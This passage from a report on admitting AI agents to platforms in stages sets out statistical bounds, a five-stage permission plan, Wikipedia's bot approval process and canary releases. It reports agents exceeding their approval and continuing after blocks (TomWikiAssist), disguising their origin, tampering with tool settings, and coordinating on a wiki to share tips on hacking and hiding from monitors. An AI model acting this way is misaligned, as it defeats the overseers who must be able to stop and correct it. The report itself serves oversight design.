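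The result is less reassuring when we count operators. If each of the 20 agents has a different operator and all 20 behave well, up to about 14% of future operators could still be malicious. The true share may be even higher, because a spammer has little reason to apply for a small trial in which staff read everything.

These calculations assume that later behaviour resembles earlier behaviour, so no sample can rule out an operator who behaves well only until access widens. Such an operator might post a thousand clean comments just to get a higher quota. A platform can limit what the operator gains if it raises quotas in small steps and checks more closely after each increase. It should never grant the power to delete things permanently, or access to private files, as a reward for good conduct.

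### A plan in five stages

The plan below is for the invented repository, and its numbers are suggestions. Agents cannot run code, read private files or delete records at any stage.

| Stage | Size and permissions | Minimum length | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test | 20 agents on a copy of the site with invented data | 1 week | Every agent has passed the four tests, and staff have rehearsed the stopping procedure | An agent reaches real data: close the test and repair the site |
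| Read-only access | The same 20 agents read public papers on the live site | 2 weeks | People notice no slowdown, and no agent has tried to open private pages | Agents slow the site, or several probe for private files |
| Reviewed writing | The same 20 agents, 50 write actions a day each; staff check every action before it takes effect | 14 days | Staff finish each day's checks, find no severe harm and can handle the next stage's likely errors | Any severe action, or a backlog of more than a day |
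| Limited writing | First the same 20 agents, then 200; comments appear at once, papers wait for review | 5 weeks | Staff notice harmful actions within half a day and can handle the likely errors at full size | Unrelated operators cause similar harm, or staff take more than a day to notice it |
| General access | Up to 2,000 agents with the same permissions; new operators start under review | No end date; a full review every six months | Not applicable | Harmful actions exceed what staff can reverse, or a platform control fails |

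Staff can estimate whether they can handle the next stage by multiplying the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions by the number of actions they expect each day. After a clean period of reviewed writing, the bound is 0.77%. If 200 agents make 10,000 write actions a day, up to 77 could be harmful. At five minutes each, one person could reverse them in about six and a half hours, which is manageable. If the repository jumped straight to 2,000 agents, up to 770 actions a day could be harmful, and reversing them would take eight people.

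Limited writing then provides better evidence for the same reviewing effort. In the first week, the original 20 agents post comments without advance review, so that staff can see the effect of that change alone. The repository then admits the other 180, and staff check a random sample of 500 actions a day for four weeks. This again makes 14,000 checks, but because there are only 70 per agent, the effective sample is about 3,146. If all are clean, the bound falls to about 0.095%, or 95 harmful actions a day at full opening. One person could reverse those in about eight hours.

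A real trial will probably include some harmful actions. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the earlier guess used in the exposure formula, staff should expect about 14 in the first 14,000. If they find none, the guess may have been too high, or harmful actions may come in clusters and the first cluster hasn't happened yet. If they find several minor ones, they can calculate a higher upper bound on the rate and admit 50 agents next instead of 200. Severe actions need a separate count because an average would hide them.

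The person on call should be able to move an operator or the whole group back a stage without a meeting. If one operator is at fault, only that operator needs to go back. If unrelated operators fail in the same way, the whole group should go back, because the next operator may fail too.

Moving an agent back a stage must also affect its queued requests. Shajari describes a trading agent whose limit falls while an approved order is still waiting. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority, and the final checkpoint rejects an order with an out-of-date number. A repository can do the same by checking an agent's current stage when the agent submits a comment and again just before the comment appears.

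If a stage has lasted twice its minimum length, staff should publish which criterion agents or staff have not met and either set a new date or end the trial.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia has long used a similar process for bots. Wikipedia's bot policy requires a separate, clearly named account for each bot and holds the operator responsible for repairing any damage. Approval works as follows:

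1. The operator describes precisely what the bot will do and shows that the community wants it done.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of experienced volunteers, usually sets a short trial.
3. The bot runs slowly enough for people to review its edits, while the operator checks them and repairs mistakes.
4. Other editors comment, and the group approves the task, extends the trial or refuses.

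The policy gets several things right. Approval covers a specific task, so a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs new permission before it removes deleted files. Small repairs need no new approval. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and any administrator can block a bot that goes beyond its approval. A bot that needs administrators' powers can first run "dry", without them, so reviewers can examine its choices before it can act on them.

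However, the policy suits programs that do one predictable job. It generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every case where a correction would be wrong. Nearly everything a language model writes depends on context. A short trial can show that a category-removal bot works, but it cannot cover the range of articles an agent might write.

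The process also depends on operators applying for approval. In March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account then admitted to being an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. The agent edited at a human pace, so a system designed to detect very fast editing did not catch it. Gizmodo reports that editors blocked the agent for running unapproved bot scripts, and that it acknowledged on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

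Blocking the account did not stop the agent. An editor had first posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent fell silent. But the block still let the account write on its own discussion page, and the agent returned there several days later. When another editor posted the same string, the agent kept writing and complained about the editor's conduct. An editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. The agent stopped writing on Wikipedia only when editors also removed its access to the discussion page.

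This is good evidence for retesting after a change and for stops that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. It also shows that a platform should check every place where a blocked account can still write. A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, ignored warnings and used home internet connections to disguise its origin, so stopping it depended entirely on the block.

The policy lets operators make a few test edits without approval on Wikipedia's practice pages, which the site calls sandboxes although they do not isolate code. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits that it attributes to OpenAI agents, almost all of them on these pages. A few edits targeted the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other sites. Wikimedia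 found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. It said the agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May, but OpenAI had not verified that link, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. A test area open to everyone needs the same quotas and security checks as the rest of the site.

English Wikipedia has since barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles, under a guideline adopted in March (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, told AFP in June that agents could alert human editors to news they might otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles,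 cofounder says*). In the stage plan, Wikipedia would therefore stay at read-only access with a separate page for suggestions, which is a reasonable place for an encyclopedia to stop.

Wikipedia's experience also shows how hard it is to measure whether a rule works. An AI-detection company flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who helps find such text, told IEEE Spectrum that the fall might be due to the rules or to AI writing that is harder to detect, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. A platform that widens access because its detector raises fewer flags could likewise be mistaking violations that are harder to detect for a drop in violations. The random samples in the stage plan therefore need human reviewers.

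### Canary releases and populations of agents

Software companies face a similar decision when they update a service. In a canary release, engineers send the new version to a small share of users or machines, perhaps 1%, and compare its errors and speed with those of the old version over the same period. If the new version does worse, software withdraws it automatically. Otherwise, the engineers increase the share in steps.

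The comparison group is the part most worth copying. If complaints about agents' comments double in a week, staff should check whether complaints about people's comments also doubled, perhaps because of a heated topic. Automatic withdrawal is also valuable because engineers may be too tired or reluctant to admit that a launch has failed.

A canary release can catch faults only in the changes that go through it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines without releasing it in stages, and millions of those machines crashed. Even a carefully run canary release can miss a fault that takes weeks to develop or appears only under full load.

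Agents are harder to sample than copies of a software update. Every copy of an update contains the same code, and engineers can choose at random which users receive it. Agents come from operators who choose to apply, and those who apply later may have different aims from those who apply first. Unlike an update, an agent may also behave differently during a test, either because it suspects the test or because its operator is waiting for the test to end.

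Agents can also affect each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began to delete the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Testing any one of those agents alone would not have revealed the exchange of tips or how the group would respond to moderators.

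A platform therefore has to test the effect of the number of agents. Staff who have watched 20 agents know little about what 200 will do when they read and answer each other. During the limited-writing stage, staff should follow whole conversations between agents as well as sample single comments, and practise deleting a thread while agents are using it. Withdrawing a bad software update usually restores the old service within minutes, but sending agents back a stage only stops new posts. Staff still have to deal with everything the agents have already written and everyone who has read it.
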